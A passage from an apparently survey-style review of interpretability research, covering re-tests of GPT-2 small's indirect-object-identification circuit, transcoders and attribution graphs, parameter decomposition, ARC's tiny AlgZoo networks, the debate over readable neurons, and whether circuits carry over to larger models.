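The phrase "the keys" caused most of the failures under the stricter rule. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives away "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In five separately generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75.0% and 93.3%. The rule counts both a wrong name and a natural continuation such as "the owner" as failures, so these failures do not necessarily mean that the model confused the two people.

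Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause of the failures in the latents of Bloom's sparse autoencoder for layer 8. The latent that best separated failures from successes is labeled on Neuronpedia as relating to cryptographic keys. Its average activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Removing the latent's contribution lowered accuracy on those 45 prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so it had detected the word "keys" without causing the failures, at least by itself at that layer. The activations alone would suggest that GPT-2 small fails because it confuses door keys with encryption keys. In the other four sets of prompts, a different latent best separated failures from successes.

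The SAE was also unnecessary for predicting failures. A simple classifier using the 768 numbers of the residual stream (AUROC 0.929) did as well as one using the 100 best SAE latents (0.927).

### All combinations of 14 heads

Most of these tests depend on a choice of candidate circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) avoided this by testing every combination of heads in a group. It used the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the second prompt, called the donor, calls for a specific different answer. The base prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the donor prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink.

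1. Run the donor prompt and save the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token.
2. Run the base prompt with those outputs in place of the heads' own, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
3. Count a success if the model now prefers "John", the donor's answer, to "Mary".

Let $\mu_S$ be the success rate for a set of heads *S*. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the size of the smallest set that exceeds it:

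$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

The team studied GPT-2 small and five models that Stanford researchers had trained with the same architecture. In each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects on 1,024 prompt pairs. They then tried all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 other prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. To check that they had not missed a smaller set by limiting the search to 14 heads, they also tested each head individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads in the model.

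| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
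| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other models need two. GPT-2 small's three are among the four S-inhibition heads in the 2022 circuit, and no other set of three from the 14 heads meets the threshold.

Three heads can be enough to change the answer here because the rest of the model stays intact. In the donor run, earlier heads have already detected that "Mary" repeats, and the S-inhibition heads have turned this into a signal to avoid that name. Copying the signal into the base run carries over the result of those earlier steps, and the base run's own name movers and MLP layers then use it to produce "John". In the 2022 faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit. The circuit's 26 heads were meant to compute the answer without the others, so they had to cover every stage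 of the computation. They also included backup heads so that the circuit would respond to damage as the full model does.

Wang and colleagues had already reversed the model's average preference with nearly the same swap, using all four S-inhibition heads. The exact test also shows how often such a swap works on individual prompts, and that swapping only one or two heads, anywhere in the model, does not work reliably.

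Eleven of the 14 heads in GPT-2 small's group belong to the published circuit. The other three, 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5, had larger individual effects in this test than 9.6, one of the three main name movers. A head's apparent importance therefore depends on the experiment, as earlier work on ablation had suggested.

### Same architecture, different heads

The five Stanford models differ from one another only in their random seed. GPT-2 small also differs from them in its training recipe and in how it scales attention scores. Any of these differences may explain the contrast between two heads and three, so only a comparison among the five isolates the effect of the seed. At a threshold of 0.95, three of the five still need two heads and the other two need three, although all five choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

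These counts can change for trivial reasons. GPT-2 small's best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, so a threshold of 91% would have given it a circuit of four heads. In the model with seed 21, the best pair's success rate moved between 93.7% and 96.3% over the second half of training. The model's circuit size at a 95% threshold therefore went from two heads to three and back, while its accuracy on the task hardly changed.

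The best single head in GPT-2 small changes the answer 7% of the time, compared with 29% to 48% in the other models. GPT-2 small spreads the decisive signal over more heads. Its three heads are also all in layers 7 and 8, while each of the other models has one in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. Some of what researchers know about the IOI circuit may therefore apply only to one training run, not to how models of this kind generally solve the task.

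He and colleagues also calculated how many trials a claim about circuit size needs when a researcher cannot test every case. That number grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance takes about four times as many trials. With a 5% limit on errors, confirming that two heads suffice in the model with seed 81 took a median of 391 randomly drawn interventions. Confirming that three suffice in GPT-2 small, where the claim barely passes, took 93,916. The usual practice of judging a claim on a fixed batch of prompts is much less reliable. A claim that was false by half a percentage point was accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

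### What stands of the 2022 account

The original account is best supported in its middle stage, where the S-inhibition heads carry the information that decides between the names and the name movers act on it. Exhaustive swapping confirmed the role of the S-inhibition heads, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the position signal, and the same heads turned out to transmit many of the model's errors. The re-tests provide less direct evidence about the early heads and do not show how an induction head's output becomes a signal about position.

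The claims about the circuit as a whole needed more correction. The circuit reproduces the model's successes much better than its failures, and the 87% figure applies to only one way of measuring. GPT-2 small probably uses more than one mechanism across different phrasings of the task. Changing the object, which was filler in the 2022 templates, can also change the model's answer.

These corrections required a fixed model and a detailed published claim about it. Zhang and colleagues could ask which heads were missing because Wang and colleagues had listed the ones they kept, with token positions. The published detail also let He and colleagues recognize the three heads that their search returned. Much of the work needed little enough compute for people outside large laboratories to do it, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their main experiment on a laptop in about 20 minutes.

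Four years of re-testing made the account of one shallow mechanism more accurate but did not extend it far beyond the choice between two names. The circuit is also now so well known that AI agents can recall it, which makes it harder to use as a test of whether they can discover circuits themselves.

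## New methods on old and very small models, 2025 to 2026

The re-tests of the IOI circuit mostly used ablation and patching, as the original work had, and most treated whole attention heads as the model's basic parts. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also tried new ways of dividing a model into parts. Some applied them to GPT-2 small, while others trained much smaller models, a few with only dozens of parameters, to find out how large a network anyone can explain completely.

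### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates one MLP layer. If several layers in a row strengthen the same piece of information, separate transcoders represent it with a new latent at each layer, and the traced circuit fills up with near-copies. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder to reduce this duplication. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of MLP layer *l* is therefore a sum over the latents of all layers up to *l*:

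$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{k}$$

Here $z^{k}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer *k*, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}$ holds the directions they write at layer *l*.

An attribution graph shows how these latents lead to the model's prediction on one particular prompt. Researchers build it in four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the attention weights, the strengths of the latents, and the error at each layer, meaning the part of the real MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.
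2. Build a replacement model for this prompt. It uses latents instead of MLP layers, adds the recorded errors back, and keeps the attention weights and normalization factors fixed. Its output on the prompt is the same as the original model's.
3. Connect every active latent, error and input token to the later latents and output logits that it affects. With attention fixed, everything between two latents is linear, so the weight of a connection is the strength of the source multiplied by a constant.
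4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.

The error nodes contain whatever the transcoder missed but don't explain it. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so on an IOI prompt it could show "Mary" reaching the output but not why the name movers attend to "Mary", which the S-inhibition heads influence.

### The greater-than task again

Anthropic used attribution graphs to study its Claude models, whose inner workings nobody had mapped in detail. With GPT-2 small, researchers could compare the graphs with an existing explanation. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability startup Goodfire, reports such a test. It used a task Hanna and colleagues had studied in 2023, in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The task suited the new method because MLP layers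 compute most of the comparison between years.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 latents for each of the 12 layers. It reached a token accuracy of 59%, a measure of how often the model still predicts the same next token after the transcoder replaces all its MLP layers. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 latents with the strongest links to each of the ten likeliest outputs. They then calculated how much each latent *f* directly promotes each end year *y*:

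$$\Big(\sum_{l} z_f\, d_f^{\,l}\Big) \cdot u_y$$

In this formula, $d_f^{\,l}$ is the direction the latent writes at layer *l*, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for the year. They repeated the calculation for about 100 start years. The table lists six of the latents they picked by hand.

| Start years with an effect | End years promoted | Ordinary text where the latent is most active |
|---|---|---|
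| Most, with little difference between them | Above 12, most strongly above 60 | Larger years in passages full of dates |
| 06 to 14 | 10 to 30 | Before the larger numbers in a series |
| 11 only | Around 11 | Before numbers under 30 |
| Below 27 | Low years | Before numbers under 31 |
| Odd years | Even years | Before the second half of a contrasting pair |
| Some years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 | Before a 2 in lists and dates |

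The graph matched the 2023 account on the main points. Information flowed from the start year to the last token, the later layers were the most active, and several of the most influential latents promoted later years. One graph gave Goodfire most of what Hanna and colleagues had needed a long series of patching experiments to establish.

The details matched less well. The MLP neurons that Hanna and colleagues described promote different years depending on the start year. The strongest latent in the new analysis depends little on the start year, and promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other latents respond to only a few start years. Hanna and colleagues had left open whether the circuit is a lookup table, and these narrow latents look like entries in one. But Bricken and colleagues had found that large dictionaries tend to split general latents into specific ones, so the transcoder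 may be responsible for the narrowness. Goodfire also selected the latents with a single prompt, which favors any latent that happens to respond to 11.

The least expected finding was a latent for odd and even years. It had the sixth-largest effect of 146 latents on the answer "20". On ordinary text, it is most active just before words such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, including odd and even. The 2023 study was unlikely to find this because its score added up the probabilities of all valid end years, which hid any preference among them.

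The evidence for that interpretation is limited to the calculated effects and example passages, which do not match for several latents. One latent affects the output only when the start year is 11, yet in other text it is active before many different numbers. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch, but it may arise because the calculation treats each latent in isolation. Ablating the parity latent on both kinds of text would be a stronger test.

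### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Another method found undescribed neurons in GPT-2 small mostly from its weights. Attention normally makes this hard, because a head divides each raw score $s_{ij}$ by a total that depends on all the tokens it can see:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies attention heads that attend broadly and whose attention scores depend little on content. The softmax denominator of these heads stays close to its average for a given kind of text, so the researchers estimated that average from a sample text and treated it as a constant. With the denominator fixed, each earlier token contributes separately to a head's output, and the combined output of several such heads becomes a linear summary of the surrounding text.

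Comparing this summary with the input weights of first-layer neurons showed which kinds of text would activate each neuron. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Elhage and colleagues had interpreted whole toy transformers from their weights in 2021, and this work does something similar for a part of GPT-2 small that includes MLP neurons. It applies to ordinary text because it does not depend on a template. However, the neurons are in the first of 12 layers, and knowing what activates them does not explain how later layers use that information.

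### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

SAEs and transcoders approximate a model, and the part they fail to reproduce has limited most of the studies that used them. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) presented a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Two earlier versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, could recover known mechanisms in toy models. Researchers had also applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had decomposed a full language model.

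Braun and colleagues used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. It is a research model about half the size of GPT-2 small, so their findings do not add to what researchers know about GPT-2.

VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each part $u_c v_c^{T}$ is a rank-one matrix, so its output depends only on the input's component along $v_c$ and always lies along $u_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number of a vector and triples the second splits into a doubling part and a tripling part. On the input (1, 0), the tripling part outputs zero and could be removed without effect, but on (1, 1) both parts matter. VPD allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through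 superposition.

A second network learns to predict how much each part matters at each token. Its output, the causal importance $g_c$, is 1 if the model needs the part in full and 0 if the part can be removed entirely. Training pushes these values down so that the model needs as few parts as possible on each input.

To check the predictions, VPD weakens the supposedly unimportant parts and runs the model again. Leaving the remainder aside, the new matrix is

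$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{T}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 keeps its full strength, and a part with importance 0 can keep any fraction of it. The model's output should hardly change, as measured by the KL divergence, for any permitted choice of the fractions $m_c$.

Testing every combination matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, which shows that the model uses both.

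There are too many combinations to try them all, so the stochastic method sampled them at random. During training, VPD also searches by gradient ascent for the combination that does the most damage, then adjusts the parts so that the model withstands it. Wang and colleagues had used a cruder search of this kind to look for weaknesses in their finished IOI circuit, and found some they could not explain. A further penalty in VPD discourages parts that the model needs on many inputs, because otherwise one part might combine several unrelated mechanisms.

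In their own comparison with transcoders, including cross-layer ones, Braun and colleagues found that VPD gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts under standard training objectives. VPD's parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders' latents and split less into narrower versions. The researchers also built attribution graphs to trace how the parts interact.

The larger difference is in attention. Transcoders replace only MLP layers, and most circuit research had treated each attention head as a unit. In the VPD model, parts with a specific function often span several heads, and Braun and colleagues could describe how these parts work together. This may matter for GPT-2 small, where He and colleagues found that no single head or pair of heads reliably carries the signal that determines which of two names the model predicts. A part that spans three S-inhibition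 heads might describe that signal better than a list of three heads, but testing this would require decomposing GPT-2 small.

As a final test, Braun and colleagues used what they had learned about what particular weights do to change, by hand, how the model predicts emoticons. The edit had the effect they predicted from those findings. By contrast, the factual edits by Meng and colleagues had worked even in layers that probably did not store the fact. The emoticon result is one edit to a narrow behavior, and Braun and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

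### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of much smaller networks. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and is trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC argues that researchers with ambitious goals have put too much effort into partly understanding very complicated models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

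ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a model's performance derived from its structure rather than from running it on examples. It judges these estimates in two ways. The first compares their accuracy with that of random testing with the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, everything about the model that must be checked as part of the explanation or is left unexplained. A fact with a one in four chance of being true by luck adds two bits. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model during training.

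The task that ARC has studied longest is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The network reads one number at a time and updates a list of hidden neurons *h*:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t)$$

After reading the last number, the model multiplies *h* by a third matrix to get one score for each position. The smallest version has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the right answer is the position of the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

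ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is never wrong. With its two neurons named *a* and *b*, the update is

$$a \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - a + b), \qquad b \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(-x + a - b)$$

and the scores for the two positions are *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*. Both neurons start at zero. If the input is 3 and then 5, the neurons are at (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which is correct. Whatever the inputs, *a* − *b* ends up as the second number minus the first.

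The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly uneven weights. ARC showed that all possible input pairs fall into six regions, and that within each region the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is right only if two weights are almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This mismatch predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

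The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the four safe regions and about 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, and so considers the model fully understood. Case-by-case checking fails for larger models because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length.

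| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 neurons | Partial |

For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as random testing.

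In the 432-parameter model, ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognizable function. Neuron 2 keeps the largest number seen before the latest one, and neuron 4 measures how far the latest number exceeds it. If the sequence is 4, 9, 7, the two neurons are at 0 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 9 and 0. Three more neurons each take a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. For neuron 7 this is the largest number so far, while neurons 6 and 1 each leave one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful for the task because the maximum without the largest number, here 9, is the second-largest, 7.

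ARC could not extend this to the whole model. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to the neurons of its hand-built version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC could therefore explain much of what these five neurons do, but could not use that explanation to derive the model's 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as by testing the model on random sequences. ARC says that deriving accuracy that efficiently for most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major research breakthrough.

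GPT-2 small has about 290,000 times as many parameters as this model, but ARC's standard is far stricter than any that researchers have applied to GPT-2 small. Formulas for five of 16 neurons would count as a strong result in most circuit studies. A researcher who wants to detect deception or correct one kind of error may never need to derive a model's accuracy from its weights. ARC's result counts more against the ambitious goal of complete reverse engineering. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who claims to understand a large model fully should be able to explain a network that does only one of them.

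ARC sees the neuron-by-neuron analysis mainly as preparation for an algorithm that would produce these estimates automatically, including for rare events that random testing would miss. Such an algorithm could make a model's behavior more predictable even if no person could follow the explanation.

### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs, transcoders and VPD are all based on the assumption that single neurons are a poor unit to study, and much of the evidence for it came from old models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and scored the explanations with a method that Cunningham and colleagues adopted for latents later that year. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

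Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed position. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly.

Some of the argument comes from another aging open model, the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were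 easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were. If the network had mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, improvements that added none should not have made so much difference.

For language models, the essay relies on Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, which are much newer than GPT-2. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to have grown out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

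Cammarata used a different model, better tools and a different definition of an interpretable neuron, so the contrast between 1.7% and 90% does not show that OpenAI's researchers misjudged GPT-2. Cammarata also acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds. Applying the new tools to GPT-2 XL, which is still available in exactly the form that OpenAI studied, would help separate these explanations for the gap.

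Other work from 2026 supports part of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. We would expect more parts than neurons if the layers stored many extra mechanisms in superposition. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater.

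The most detailed evidence comes from a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Its subject is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some had several. The researchers judged these roles by what activates a neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, not only by whether the example texts looked similar.

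inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The question was how many neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A person who could read every neuron would therefore still have far more of them to combine when explaining one prediction of a large model. The result also suggests that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 7.8%, is an unusually favorable case.

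Other researchers doubted how much the essay changes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the meaning of "readable". Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

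testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returns to the reasons that Elhage and colleagues gave for the field in 2021, which included anticipating harmful behavior that nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not cover what the neuron does in an unfamiliar situation. Feature absorption caused the same difficulty for SAEs.

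### AI systems as interpreters

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and larger models have millions, so people cannot study them all by hand. OpenAI's 2023 project had GPT-4 explain each neuron from example passages. Newer systems can test and revise their explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that separates a neuron's different uses, writes an explanation and improves it by comparing predicted activations with real ones. On three open models, these explanations predicted activations better than ones written in a single pass.

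Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons by running experiments on them, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. The descriptions also helped to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This work comes closer than most earlier work to predicting how part of a model will respond to untested inputs, but it concerns one neuron at a time, not the model's answer.

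If AI agents can do this work reliably, interpretability research could move much faster. Researchers know enough about GPT-2 small to check an agent's findings against published work, but language models have learned from that work too. Papers, tutorials and code about the IOI circuit have been public since 2022, so an agent that names heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers may be remembering them rather than finding them by experiment. Agreement with the published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the agent could analyze an unfamiliar model. The published circuit is also an imperfect standard because it reproduces few of the model's errors, and an agent that found a better circuit could score lower for differing from it.

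Judging an agent by its predictions avoids part of this problem, since the predictions can be checked against the network itself. Another option is to train a new model with the same architecture, which takes little compute for a model of GPT-2's class. He and colleagues found that models from different training runs use different heads for IOI, so remembered head numbers would be wrong. An agent might still remember the general plan of the circuit and look for heads that fit it. A new model would also have no checked results, so people would have to repeat much of the analysis before they could grade the agent's work.

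## What carried over to larger and newer models

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tested whether methods, motifs and whole circuits from work on GPT-2 small carry over to other models. The evidence is strongest for methods and weakest for whole circuits. A method carries over if it gives useful results on a new model, even if everything it finds there is different. A motif, such as the induction head, carries over if other models contain the same kind of part. A whole circuit carries over only if the same kinds of parts, connected in the same way, produce the same behavior in another model.

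### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on a much larger model, Chinchilla. This Google DeepMind model has 70 billion parameters, about 560 times as many as GPT-2 small. The task came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions with four answers labeled A to D, and smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do it. The table shows how often three sizes of Chinchilla were right, scored by the letter or by the text of the answer. Guessing gives 25%.

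| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Only the largest model did better than guessing on an artificial quiz that needed no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, rather than because the task is hard.

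The team calculated how much each of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers adds directly to the score of the right letter, as others had done for GPT-2 small. Together, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the team copied in the outputs that these 45 parts had produced on another question, the model mostly gave that question's letter.

In the circuit, "content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching letter, which they copy to the output. Merullo and colleagues also found content gatherers in GPT-2 medium.

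The team had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work as well with other labels, but with random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss. The dimensions therefore encode partly an item's position in the list and partly the letters A to D themselves. The methods worked at this scale, but they left the same kind of gap as in GPT-2 small, where researchers knew which heads mattered before they knew what information the heads exchanged. The team also did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

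### The IOI circuit across Pythia models

A circuit found in a fully trained model might not describe the same model earlier in training, or a larger model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each checkpoint and task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and two grammar tasks.

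The motifs carried over well. In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner.

The particular heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, although the model's performance held steady. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that role to another head. Retraining a model from a new random seed changes which heads do a job, and this study shows that continued training can too.

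Tigges and colleagues checked whether the steps of the IOI circuit stayed the same by comparing the effect of ablating the expected heads at each step with the effect of ablating every component that could feed that step. The name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step, and the expected heads at earlier steps generally accounted for more than 50%. Once the circuit had formed, these shares changed little in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

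The Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues is the best evidence that a whole circuit can carry over to other models, though only in outline. All but the smallest Pythia model used duplicate token heads. Copy suppression heads helped these models by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. Larger models had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The Pythia models share the same training text and nearly the same design, so they are more alike than models from different companies. Tigges and colleagues warn that models may agree less on harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching an answer.

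### Architecture and size

Tracing circuits would eventually become impractical if they always grew with the model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and concluded that the type of attention is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries.

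Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance. For factual recall, the table uses only facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
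| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than the differences within them, but it has several possible causes. The models differ in training text, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of architecture. The ablations are also unequal, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts the six heads that use it.

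A small count doesn't mean that the circuit is simple either. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI and factual recall is in the first layer, where damage may spoil everything computed later. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 small, where ablating the first MLP layer made the wrong name more likely than the right one, but nobody concluded that the layer was the whole circuit. Venkatesh's control ablations removed heads in other layers, so they don't test whether losing the first-layer head damages the model in general.

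The Pythia counts also depend on the test. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only four on the larger set of facts that the model itself knew. Pythia-160M showed no working induction, although the IOI circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in it includes induction heads. The study weakens the assumption that bigger models must have more scattered circuits, but it is weak evidence that they are easier to understand.

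In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) held more of the training fixed by comparing GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer copy that started from every other layer of the original and then learned to imitate its predictions. They tested the copy on the two best-known circuits. On IOI, GPT-2 small was right 94.8% of the time and the copy only 35.2%, so the copy usually preferred the repeated name. They found no head in the copy that acts as a name mover.

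The copy kept most of the greater-than behavior, giving valid end years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for the original. Its head 4.1 attends to the start year much as head 9.1 does in GPT-2 small, with an average correlation of 0.945. According to Hanna and colleagues, such heads only pass the year to MLP layers, which do the comparison, so the match is evidence for only one part of the circuit. Even a model made directly from GPT-2 small can therefore lose one circuit and keep another in a different place.

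### A circuit for in-context learning

The most detailed circuit found in newer models is for learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts in which each line has a short sentence followed by an invented label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The last line leaves the label blank. The model cannot have memorized what the labels mean, so it has to infer this from the examples. Gao and Gao traced the process in Qwen3-4B and checked it in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

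In Qwen3-4B it works roughly as follows.

1. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "pleasant", to the position of the label after it. That position now holds both the class and the label.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. Two heads do much of this.
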